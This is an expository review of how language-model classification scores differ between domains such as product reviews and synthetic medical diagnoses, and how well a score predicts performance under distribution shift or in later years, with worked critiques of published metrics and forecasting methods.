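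Accuracy can be misleading for this second mode. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time with the earliest evidence and 34% of the time with the latest. Its macro F1 with the earliest evidence would be only 30%, so macro F1 is the better score to compare.

The test also checks whether models rely on what they remember about real people. It replaces names with invented ones throughout the claim and the evidence, then combines the loss in score with the share of answers that change:

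contamination score = loss in score × share of answers that change × 100

A high value suggests a model was using its memory of the names, but a low value is less informative because changed answers can cancel out in the score.

*LiveFact* shows that a model can judge claims about events absent from its training data if it is given evidence along with them, and that its accuracy then depends heavily on how complete the evidence is. It does not measure how much accuracy a model loses with age, because all the events in its first edition come from one month.

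### When the date of a text matters

The effect of time on accuracy depends on what information a classifier needs to choose the right label. "Stopped working after a week" would have been a negative review in 2001 and still is, so a shop that sorts reviews has little reason to expect a sudden loss of accuracy. A change in the share of reviews in each class is a greater risk.

Classifiers can lose accuracy on later text when a new word expresses the opinion or insult they need to detect. A newer model or further pretraining on recent text may help, as further pretraining did for RoBERTa on climate tweets. New events can also lower accuracy when the label depends on facts, in which case the remedy is to give the model current evidence.

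Changed norms are harder to handle. They are a case of concept shift, so even a model that has learned both the old and new meanings of an insult needs a new instruction or new labels.

It is unclear how large these effects are for the strongest models available in late 2026. GPT-4o is the newest general-purpose model in the year-by-year comparisons above, and most of the other comparisons used much smaller models. Current models were trained on more recent text, so unfamiliar words should cause them fewer problems. But a later training cutoff doesn't update labels or instructions that an organisation wrote years earlier.

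## Why does the same model score high in one domain and low in another?

A model can score about 80% in one domain and below 40% in another because the two tests differ in more than their subject. They may have different numbers of labels, the label names in one may describe the annotators' rules better, and testers may treat unclear answers differently. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found gaps of this size between product reviews and medical diagnoses. Both present their scores as evidence of how well models perform under distribution shift, but most of the gap could have other causes.

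### ChatGPT in February 2023

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and nine other models zero-shot. It used two datasets to test distribution shift. One contains customer reviews from the online shop Flipkart, labelled positive, neutral or negative. The other, *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), contains about 1.3 million invented patients and was created for research on automatic diagnosis. For each patient, the prompt gave the age, gender, first complaint and answers to a doctor's questions, and the model chose one of 49 diseases or "cannot decide".

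ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time, so the tests were small. Wang and colleagues used the 331 Flipkart reviews that were 150 to 160 characters long and 100 randomly chosen DDXPlus records.

| Model | Flipkart, F1 | DDXPlus, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| Flan-T5-L | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| DeBERTa-L | 60.6 | 4.5 |
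| Random guessing, as reported | 20.0 | 4.0 |

On reviews, ChatGPT only tied with DeBERTa-L, which has 435 million parameters. On diagnoses, the three OpenAI models were well ahead of the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is better than other models at understanding dialogue, but its 0.6-point lead over text-davinci-003 on 100 records could easily be due to chance.

The adversarial half of the study used AdvGLUE and ANLI and reported "attack success rates". ChatGPT's rates match its errors divided by all the texts in each test: 59 of 148 on SST-2, 14 of 78 on QQP and 39 of 121 on MNLI. They are therefore error rates, not true attack success rates, and without ChatGPT's accuracy on the original texts, we can't tell how much the alterations reduced it.

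Subtracting them from 100% gives ChatGPT's accuracy. The last column shows how far that accuracy goes from guessing towards a perfect score.

| Test | What the model decides | Accuracy | Guessing | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 82.0% | 50% | 64% |
| MNLI | Whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another | 67.8% | 33.3% | 52% |
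| RTE | Whether one text supports another | 75.3% | 50% | 51% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 65.5% | 50% | 31% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 60.1% | 50% | 20% |
| ANLI | The same as MNLI | 44.7% | 33.3% | 17% |

### Three open models in 2024

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested two Llama-2 models and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, which has 45 billion parameters, on the same two datasets. They used 300 Flipkart reviews and probably the same 100 DDXPlus records that Wang and colleagues had prepared, since they describe DDXPlus as a dataset of 100 records.

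| Model | Flipkart, accuracy | Flipkart, F1 | DDXPlus, accuracy | DDXPlus, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.713 | 0.793 | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.807 | 0.846 | 0.370 | 0.320 |

Mixtral's accuracy was 43.7 points lower on diagnoses. The samples are small, but the 95% interval for the difference is about 33 to 54 points, so chance does not explain it.

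Scores also varied widely in the adversarial half. When PromptRobust altered the instruction for SST-2, Mixtral averaged 80.2%. When AdvGLUE++ altered the texts, accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.4% | 48.8% | 35.2% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.1% | 57.4% | 40.4% | 27.6% |
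| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

Mixtral scores below the level of guessing on both QNLI and MNLI. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with nuanced reasoning on these tasks, but weak reasoning alone would not push a score below guessing. AdvGLUE++ consists of texts that had fooled other models, and such texts can mislead a new model more often than not. Unusable answers would also lower the score.

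Which task gets the higher score also varies. ChatGPT did better on the altered MNLI texts in AdvGLUE than on the altered SST-2 texts, the reverse of Mixtral's result on AdvGLUE++. The gap between Mixtral's 73% and 28% may therefore be due as much to how the altered texts were made as to any difference between judging sentiment and judging inference.

### Fifty options instead of three

The most obvious difference between Flipkart reviews and DDXPlus diagnoses is the number of labels. Flipkart has three and DDXPlus has 50, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time on Flipkart and 2% of the time on DDXPlus. Mixtral's 80.7% on Flipkart is about 2.4 times the guessing rate, while its 37% on DDXPlus is over 18 times the guessing rate.

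The diseases are also easy to confuse. *DDXPlus* covers conditions that involve cough, sore throat or breathing difficulties, according to *CLIMB* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the data. The options include bronchitis, bronchiolitis and pneumonia, and both stable and unstable angina. Each record has one true disease and a list of plausible alternatives, called a differential diagnosis. Both studies gave no credit for naming one of the alternatives. If several diseases fit the same symptoms, even an ideal classifier would sometimes be wrong.

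### How many of the reviews were positive?

Class proportions affect the comparison too, and neither study reports them for Flipkart. The scores of two weak models give a clue. GPT-J-6B and BLOOM have identical results on seven of the eight tests in the ChatGPT study, including an F1 of 28.0 on Flipkart. The likeliest explanation is that each model gave one fixed label to every text in a test. If that label was "positive" on Flipkart, and if F1 is the macro average over three classes, the share p of positive reviews follows:

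0.28 = (1/3) × 2p / (1 + p), and therefore p ≈ 0.72

Always answering "positive" would then produce very different scores depending on the metric:

| Metric | Score for always answering "positive" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% |
| Weighted F1 | 61% |
| Macro F1 | 28% |

Wang and colleagues do not say which F1 average they used, but macro F1 fits their numbers. In the tables by Yang and colleagues, recall almost always equals accuracy, which suggests they used weighted averages. Llama-2-7B's F1 of 79.3 on Flipkart and ChatGPT's 60.6 are therefore probably different metrics, so they do not show that Llama-2-7B was better.

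Mixtral's 80.7% is also less impressive if 72% of its reviews were positive as well, because always answering "positive" would then score 72%. Mixtral would have covered only about 30% of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score. On diagnoses, it covered 36% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, or 33% if the baseline is always naming the most common disease and that disease made up 6% of the records. By this measure, Mixtral did about equally well in the two domains, so the raw gap of 43.7 points could largely disappear when accuracy is measured against a baseline. The calculation is rough because the 72% is inferred from a different sample.

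### Real reviews and invented patients

Customers wrote the Flipkart reviews, whereas a program generated the DDXPlus patients from diagnostic rules, a medical knowledge base and simulated demographics. Wang and colleagues translated the original records from French using dictionaries supplied with the dataset. The resulting dialogues may not resemble the way patients describe their symptoms, so the low score is weak evidence of how a model would do with real patients.

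A sample of 100 records for 49 diseases has about two per disease. Even if all the diseases were equally common, we would expect about six to be missing. This makes macro F1 particularly unreliable. *H-DDx* (2025), a more recent evaluation, drew 730 records in the same proportions as the full dataset. For a score of 37%, the larger sample would reduce the margin of error from 9.5 points to 3.5.

Some of Flipkart's labels are doubtful, which is a different problem. In the ChatGPT study, one review begins "worst product dont buy" and describes smoke coming out of the appliance, but its official label is positive. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered "negative" and were marked wrong. Labels for three-star reviews can also be inconsistent. In a copy of Flipkart data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, two three-star reviews of the same air cooler have the summary "fair",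 but one is labeled positive and the other neutral. Such labels probably make the models' scores on reviews too low, so correcting them could widen the gap between reviews and diagnoses.

The Flipkart rows in that copy are also grouped by product. Yang and colleagues used the first 300 reviews of the right length. If their file had the same order, those reviews may have come from relatively few products, which would make them less informative than a random sample of the same size.

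### Answers that hedge or break the format

Some of the diagnosis scores may be low because models did not answer in the expected form. ChatGPT often offered suggestions and recommended seeing a doctor instead of naming one disease. This counts as an error in the test, as does choosing "cannot decide", though it may be sensible behaviour for a chatbot. The models were also told to answer in a single word, although 28 of the 49 disease names have more than one. Wang and colleagues processed some outputs by hand but do not report how many answers remained unusable.

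Yang and colleagues asked for answers in JSON, a format that programs can read easily, and they suspect the extra formatting instructions distracted the models from the task. Their results also suggest that the number of scored records varied. Accuracy on 100 records must be a whole percentage, but five of their DDXPlus results with one family of methods, such as 43.6%, are not. They may have left out answers that a program could not read, which would make those scores too high, or they may have averaged several runs.

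Other evaluations show that answer format can matter even for simpler tasks. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) used software meant to make models give structured answers. Some open models still added explanations in as many as 10% of cases, which they counted as errors.

### No earlier period to compare with

Neither study tested the models on comparable texts from an earlier period, so neither measured a loss of accuracy over time. Wang and colleagues infer temporal shift from the release of both datasets in 2022, after ChatGPT's training text ended in 2021. But customers may have written the reviews much earlier, and none of the six columns listed in Baselight's *Flipkart Product Reviews With Sentiment Dataset* gives a date. DDXPlus has no real patients, so its records do not reflect how people wrote in a particular year.

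Wang and colleagues acknowledge that product reviews and medical text are common on the internet, so the datasets may not differ much from ChatGPT's training data. They leave a comparison with data from before 2021 to future work. Yang and colleagues assume that both datasets are out of distribution, but the models in their study came out after the datasets did, so the argument from release dates does not apply. A low score on DDXPlus therefore shows that the task was hard for these models as posed, but not that their accuracy had fallen from a higher level.

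### Two attempts to raise the scores with prompts

Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that change the input without retraining the model:

- **Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP).** The model looks for misleading or noisy parts of the text, rewrites them, compares the two versions and checks whether any problems remain. It then classifies the text and checks its own answer. The team used the original instructions, designed for adversarial text, and a second set (AHP2) that asks about unfamiliar expressions instead.
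- **In-Context Rewriting (ICR).** The model sees examples of familiar text and rewrites the input to resemble them before classifying it.

The table gives accuracy. The starred value replaces a printed 0.600 that is almost certainly an error.

| Dataset and model | No remedy | AHP | AHP2 | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipkart, Llama-2-7B | 0.713 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.673 |
| Flipkart, Llama-2-13B | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
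| Flipkart, Mixtral | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| DDXPlus, Llama-2-7B | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.160* |
| DDXPlus, Llama-2-13B | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.218 | 0.160 |
| DDXPlus, Mixtral | 0.370 | 0.436 | 0.600 | 0.410 |

Weighted recall must equal accuracy, but two cells break this rule. For Llama-2-7B with ICR on DDXPlus, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.600, a recall of 0.160 and an F1 of 0.180. At accuracy a, weighted F1 cannot be lower than 2a² / (1 + a), which is 0.45 when a is 0.600. The true accuracy must therefore be much lower, and 0.160 fits the other numbers. Yang and colleagues treat the 0.600 as a real improvement and find it curious that the larger Llama did not improve as well. With the corrected value, ICR improved the smaller model's accuracy by two points, or two records.

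The other cell is Llama-2-7B's result on Flipkart without a remedy, where accuracy is 0.713 and recall is 0.813. The lower value is more plausible because F1 is higher than accuracy in every other Flipkart result with a precision above 0.9, and it would not be here if accuracy were 0.813. The choice determines whether AHP's 0.773 is an improvement or a decline.

Mixtral's rise from 0.37 to 0.60 with AHP2 is the largest gain in the table and too large to be chance, but AHP2's last step could explain it even if the model had not learned to handle unfamiliar medical language. That step shows the model the list of diseases again, asks it to correct a wrong answer and tells it to repair faulty JSON. The second list also leaves out "cannot decide", so a model that had declined to answer had to choose a disease. Any of these changes could raise accuracy without the rewriting. The same step may have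 hurt Llama-2-7B, which fell to 0.051, if the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

Accuracy can also improve because a model chooses the most common label more often. With AHP2 on Flipkart, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose by 10 points but its weighted F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.758, which would fit the model choosing "positive" more often. Yang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes made reviews more positive when rewriting them.

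The remedies were just as uneven on adversarial inputs. AHP raised Mixtral's average accuracy under altered instructions from 80.2% to 85.5%, but the whole gain came from one type of alteration, on which accuracy rose from 48.8% to 86.0%. Average accuracy on the other types fell from 88.0% to 85.4%. On AdvGLUE++, both AHP and ICR raised Mixtral's accuracy on MNLI and QNLI, where it had been worse than guessing, and lowered it on SST-2 and QQP, where it had been better. Rewriting a text may remove both the wording that misleads a model and some of the information the model needs.

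### Sentiment is easier than emotion

Recent comparisons cover more datasets, which makes the causes of the differences easier to see. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models zero-shot on 22 English datasets with 2 to 77 labels each. For general-purpose language models, it counted the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so hedging and formatting could not lower the score. The table gives average macro F1 for three of the models. Qwen3-Reranker-8B is a specialised model that scores how well each label description matches a text.

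| Task type | Datasets | Labels | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3-Reranker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6 | 2–3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Topic | 11 | 2–56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Intent | 3 | 2–77 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 2 | 6–32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Qwen3-8B scores 58 points lower on emotion than on sentiment. This gap is wider than Mixtral's between reviews and diagnoses, even though the format was controlled.

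The number of labels explains only part of this pattern. Seven of the eleven topic datasets have two labels, like most of the sentiment datasets, but the models score much lower on topics. Those seven include tests for insults, threats and offensive posts, where annotators have to decide what counts. The reranker's scores on the three intent datasets are all within about 0.05 of 0.70, although those datasets have 2, 59 and 77 labels. Random guessing would score much higher with 2 labels than with 59 or 77, so these similar scores represent very different levels of performance.

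Scores also vary within each type of task. The standard deviation of Qwen3-8B's scores is 0.23 across the topic datasets, compared with 0.08 across the sentiment datasets, so knowing that a task is topic classification gives only a rough idea of the score to expect. Some of the public datasets may also have been in the models' training data, which could make those tasks look easier than they are.

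### The same texts with more labels

Comparing label sets on the same texts shows the effect of the number of labels more clearly. Vajjala and Shimangaud used a collection of voice assistant commands labeled in two ways, with 18 broad domains and with 60 specific intents. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on examples written by language models and tested the classifiers on the real commands. The table gives average accuracy over eight languages.

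| Model that wrote the training examples | 18 labels | 60 labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 64% | 48% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 40% | 19 points |

Scores fell by 12 to 19 points when the number of labels more than tripled. These classifiers were trained on the task, so the loss for a zero-shot model could be different.

Vajjala and Shimangaud also compared zero-shot models with a simple classifier trained on all the human-labelled data. GPT-4 and Aya-Expanse beat the classifier on sentiment, which had three labels. The classifier did better on the tasks with 6, 18 and 60 labels, and its lead tended to grow with the number of labels. Part of that growth may come from extra training data, since the two tasks with the most labels had 12,000 training examples per language, compared with 1,839 for sentiment.

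Accuracy also varies by language, and GPT-4's differed by an average of 13 points between its best and worst languages. Most models did worst in Arabic on three of the tasks but in French on sentiment. French is unlikely to be hard for these models in general, so the French tweets or their labels are probably harder than the others. The voice commands are translations of one another, so they allow a fairer comparison between languages. On the 18-label version, the classifier trained on human-labelled data reached 90% in English but only 58% in Arabic.

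### When one label accounts for the gap

A model can also do very well on one label and fail on another within the same dataset. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* compares how well models sort 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. The table gives the F1 for some of these types. ConfliBERT is a small model specialised for text about conflict and fine-tuned on this task.

| Attack type | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | ConfliBERT, fine-tuned |
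|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Kidnapping | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Hijacking | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Armed assault | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Unknown | 0.07 | 0.65 |

Gemini almost matches ConfliBERT on bombings, since words like "explosion" and "detonated" usually identify the type of attack. It scores 0.07 on "Unknown" because the label is unclear, not because the model lacks knowledge about terrorism. Annotators use this label when no other type fits, and the name does not indicate how little information an incident report must contain to qualify. None of the six prompted models scored above 0.17 on it.

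How rare a label is does not explain the result either. "Unknown" makes up about 11% of the labels in the full test set and hijacking only 0.4%, but Gemini does far better on hijackings. The hijacking score is uncertain, however, because the sample has only about ten cases.

The prompt may have lowered accuracy further. The paper describes the test as zero-shot, but its appendix shows five worked examples in the prompt. All five assign the incident one or more specific types, and none uses "Unknown". These examples may have biased the models toward specific answers.

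ConfliBERT's macro F1 is 10.6 points higher than Gemini's over all nine types, but only about 4.5 points higher without "Unknown". More than half of Gemini's deficit therefore comes from one label, which the prompt did not adequately define. Someone who read only the averages might mistake the whole deficit for a general weakness on conflict reports.

### How to compare two domains fairly

A fair comparison needs two reference points for each domain. The lower one is the score of a method that ignores the text, such as always choosing the most common label. The upper one is the score of a classifier trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, which gives an idea of how much the texts and labels allow. A model's position between them is:

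relative score = (model − lower baseline) / (trained classifier − lower baseline)

Suppose Mixtral's two accuracies came with these invented baselines:

| | Reviews | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 72% | 6% |
| Mixtral | 81% | 37% |
| Trained classifier | 90% | 68% |
| Relative score | 50% | 50% |

Mixtral would be halfway between the baselines in both domains, so the 44-point gap would come from differences between the tasks. If the trained classifier reached 99% on diagnoses instead, Mixtral's relative score there would be 33%, which would suggest a real weakness in that domain. Neither study trained a classifier on its data, so we cannot tell from their results which case applies.

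Some evidence suggests that comparing a language model with a trained baseline makes differences between domains easier to see. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked language models to predict one column of a table from the others, using 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine and finance. They scored each task by how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. When they divided each score by that of a trained model, the share between datasets rose to 53%. Some columns are hard for any model to predict, which had made it harder to see from the raw scores where GPT-4o-mini was relatively strong or weak. The inputs were tables turned into text, so the percentages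 may not carry over to ordinary text classification.

The trained baseline is an imperfect reference because its score depends on the amount of labelled data and on the model used. For example, a zero-shot model could look relatively good on Arabic voice commands only because the trained classifier reaches just 58% there. A trained classifier can also learn an annotator's mistakes, so on a dataset like Flipkart it may score higher by reproducing wrong labels.

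The tester can check some of the other explanations by measuring recall for each label and counting unusable answers. To measure the effect of having 50 options, the tester can offer the model only three for each patient, the true disease and two others, so that guessing is right 33% of the time, as it is on reviews. The test remains medically difficult if the two others come from the patient's differential diagnosis.

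## How well does a score predict performance on another shift or after deployment?

An ordinary test score often predicts which of several similar models will do better on shifted text, but not how much accuracy they will lose. Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. A recent score on the same task predicts next year's score better than an average over many years does.

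### Ordinary and shifted scores

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and tested each on images from the same source as its training data and on images from a shifted source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitably stretched scale, the models fell close to a straight line. For satellite images, where the training data ended in 2013 and the shifted test began in 2016, the line explained 98% of the variation between models.

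The relationship did not hold everywhere. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue samples from hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked for the same relationship in language tasks. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and ordinary testing, plus three shifted datasets. To get models with a wide range of ordinary scores, they varied model size, training time, the number of labelled examples and the number of trainable parameters.

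For sentiment, finding names in text and most toxicity datasets, scores on the shifted test rose linearly with scores on the ordinary test. The slope was below 1, so each extra point on the ordinary test came with less than one extra point on the shifted test, and better models had larger gaps between the two scores. For finding answers in a passage, the shifted score rose slowly at first and then faster as the ordinary score increased.

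On natural language inference, where the model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, the score on shifted data often fell before it rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting shared words, and only later learn the task. But in their main example, accuracy on shifted data stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so this pattern may be weak evidence about models that can do the task.

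For one pair of toxicity datasets, the models with the best ordinary scores had the worst shifted ones. The ordinary test used comments from the Civil Comments platform, and the shifted test, AdvCivil, used adversarially altered versions of such comments. Yuan and colleagues again suspect shortcuts, but their results for two other models point to class proportions:

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
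|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, zero-shot | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples in the prompt | 89.7% | 20.2% |
| Sum | 100.3% | 101.1% |

T0's and LLaMA's accuracies on each dataset add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if T0 labeled nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA labeled nearly every comment harmless. In that case, about 10% of Civil Comments and about 80% of AdvCivil would be toxic. Any model that learned to label comments harmless more often would then score higher on the ordinary test and lower on the shifted one, even if the alterations had no effect on it. Macro recall would have avoided this problem.

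Ordinary scores are also less useful for comparing different kinds of model. The table compares the sentiment accuracy of a T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews with that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, used zero-shot:

| Test texts | T5, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Film reviews | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Tweets | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 47.4% | 74.5% |

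Anyone who tested both models only on Amazon reviews would choose T5, which is the worse model on the other three sources. But the table exaggerates T5's weakness, because Yuan and colleagues chose the shifted datasets partly for how badly a T5 model did on them. They left out Yelp reviews, on which T5 scored 89.3%. They also note that nobody knows which of these datasets count as shifted for GPT-3.5, since its training data may include any of them.

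### Effective robustness

If shifted scores usually rise with ordinary scores, a high shifted score may only mean that a model is good at the task. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above or below the level its ordinary accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

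The function β is the line through the scores of standard models, fitted on a scale of log-odds, log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), because accuracy itself cannot go beyond 0 or 1. In their example, model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds. It then predicts the following:

| | Ordinary | Shifted | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
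| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | +6.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 83.2% | −7.2 points |

Model A is more robust than its ordinary score predicts, but model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, so a shop that expects shifted reviews should choose B. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy.

To check that a method is worth using, Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained image models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Yet for a common type of model, robustness training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models were less accurate on the shifted frames,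 but by less than their low accuracy on the ordinary test would have predicted.

Effective robustness depends on which ordinary test is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the original measure "single-ID" because it uses only one in-distribution test set. In the sentiment comparison above, Amazon reviews are the ordinary test for T5 but not for GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned on them. GPT-3.5 would lie far above a line fitted to T5 models, partly because fine-tuning gave T5 an advantage on the Amazon reviews used to fit that line.

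### Does robustness to one shift carry over to another?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

For language models, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, compared natural language inference tests with one another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on that dataset and seven others at many points during training. The shifted scores would tend to rise together simply because the model was learning the task, so the team removed that effect:

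residual on test d = score on d − score on d predicted from the ordinary test

partial correlation of tests d₁ and d₂ = correlation between their residuals

The residual is effective robustness, calculated for successive versions of one model. The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern, though they would mostly be positive if robustness were a general property. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the results more consistent.

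The final scores of two large models show the practical consequence. Both learned from the same dataset, SNLI:

| Test | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| SciTail (shifted) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (shifted) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears more robust than OLMo2 on SciTail but less robust on PAWS, so which model someone would choose depends on which test they used. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these tests.

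Some of the irregularity is probably noise. OPT models of every size scored between 46% and 51% on PAWS, so their residuals on that test may be little more than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also studied only one task and could not rule out that the models had seen the test data in pretraining. Their result is good evidence against relying on a single shifted test, but it does not show that different kinds of robustness are unrelated.

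Yang and colleagues measured how results on adversarial tests correlate with results on their review and diagnosis tests. They report a neutral correlation for Llama-2-7B, negative for Llama-2-13B and positive for Mixtral. For each benchmark, they rescaled a model's accuracy under three or four prompting strategies so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then plotted the adversarial results against those from the review and diagnosis tests, fitted a line and used its slope as the correlation coefficient.

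Two of the benchmarks show what rescaling does to the results for Llama-2-13B. The table uses the three strategies that the benchmarks share:

| Strategy | PromptRobust | Rescaled | Flipkart | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.4% | 0.85 | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| AHP | 58.3% | 0 | 80.5% | 1 |
| ICR | 80.9% | 1 | 75.2% | 0 |

A difference of 5.3 points on 300 Flipkart reviews counts as much as one of 22.6 points on PromptRobust. With three independent points, even a correlation of −0.99 would not be statistically significant. Combining more benchmarks adds points to the plot without adding strategies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AHP's poor result on one benchmark strongly affected their conclusion.

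Their calculation is also narrower than the question in their title. It tests whether a prompting strategy that helps a given model on adversarial text also helps it on other text, but not whether models that resist attacks also perform well under natural shifts. A comparison across many models, like the earlier one between ordinary and dated hate speech tests, would be more informative.

### Web text from different years

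Predicting a score after deployment also means predicting across time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, provide the broadest evidence on this, in a paper from October 2026. They began by training small language models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and testing each model on text from every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, then:

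excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Excess loss is a model's loss minus that of a model trained on the test year. The subtraction removes the effect of that year's difficulty, as do the fixed-period tests by Luu and colleagues. In all three web collections, excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test text. It was also larger when models were tested on text later than their training text, as they always are in deployment, than when they were tested on earlier text.

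These losses measure how well a model predicts the next token, so they do not show how many points of classification accuracy it would lose. Some of the change came from how the text was collected. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, greatly expanded the range of sites it covered.

### Old scores become less useful

Thomas and colleagues then tested finished models on 12 datasets whose texts have dates. Several are classification tasks, such as sorting research papers by title (from Wild-Time), assigning patents to technical classes and identifying the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. They used 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They also ran six Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and counted these separately, for a total of 19.

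A fixed model's score could rise or fall on later inputs. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on later examples in SCIDOCA, where the model works out which paper a hidden citation refers to, and better on later examples in StreamingQA, where it answers questions about news stories. Neither trend necessarily reflects the model's age. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses among all the papers that an article cites, so the task would become harder if reference lists grew longer. The StreamingQA stories end in 2020, years before GPT-5.6 came out.

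Across all the open models combined, the error in predicting one year's score from an earlier year's score grew with each additional year between the two. Large errors grew the most. Relying on a score from several years ago is therefore especially risky for a team that needs to avoid performance much worse than predicted.

### Forecasting next year's score

Many benchmarks combine texts from different years into one score. Choosing a model by that score amounts to predicting that next year will resemble the average of all past years. Thomas and colleagues compared this prediction with several alternatives.

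Suppose a shop's classifier scored 80%, 78%, 77%, 74% and 73% on reviews from five successive years, and goes on to score 74% in the sixth. The shop could have made its forecast in four simple ways:

- The mean of all five scores is 76.4%.
- The latest score is 73%.
- A straight line through the scores falls by 1.8 points a year and reaches 71% in year six.
- Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new score. If it starts at 80% and moves halfway each time, the estimate goes to 79%, 78%, 76% and finally 74.5%.

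The table compares the errors in this invented example with the average errors Thomas and colleagues found, all in points. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model for forecasting time series.

| Forecast | Error in the example | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 2.4 | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 3.0 | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.37 |
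| Latest score | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | – | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Predictions based only on the latest year's score had a 35% lower average error than predictions based on the mean of all years. Chronos-2, a forecasting model, lowered the error by less than a further tenth of a point, so a team that tests once a year gains almost nothing from using such a model.

For monthly scores, however, exponential smoothing and even a straight line predict better than the latest score, probably because monthly scores have more sampling noise. Several of the datasets have 10,000 texts per year, or about 830 per month. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a year and 1.6 points for a month. Smoothing averages out some of that noise while still giving recent months more weight.

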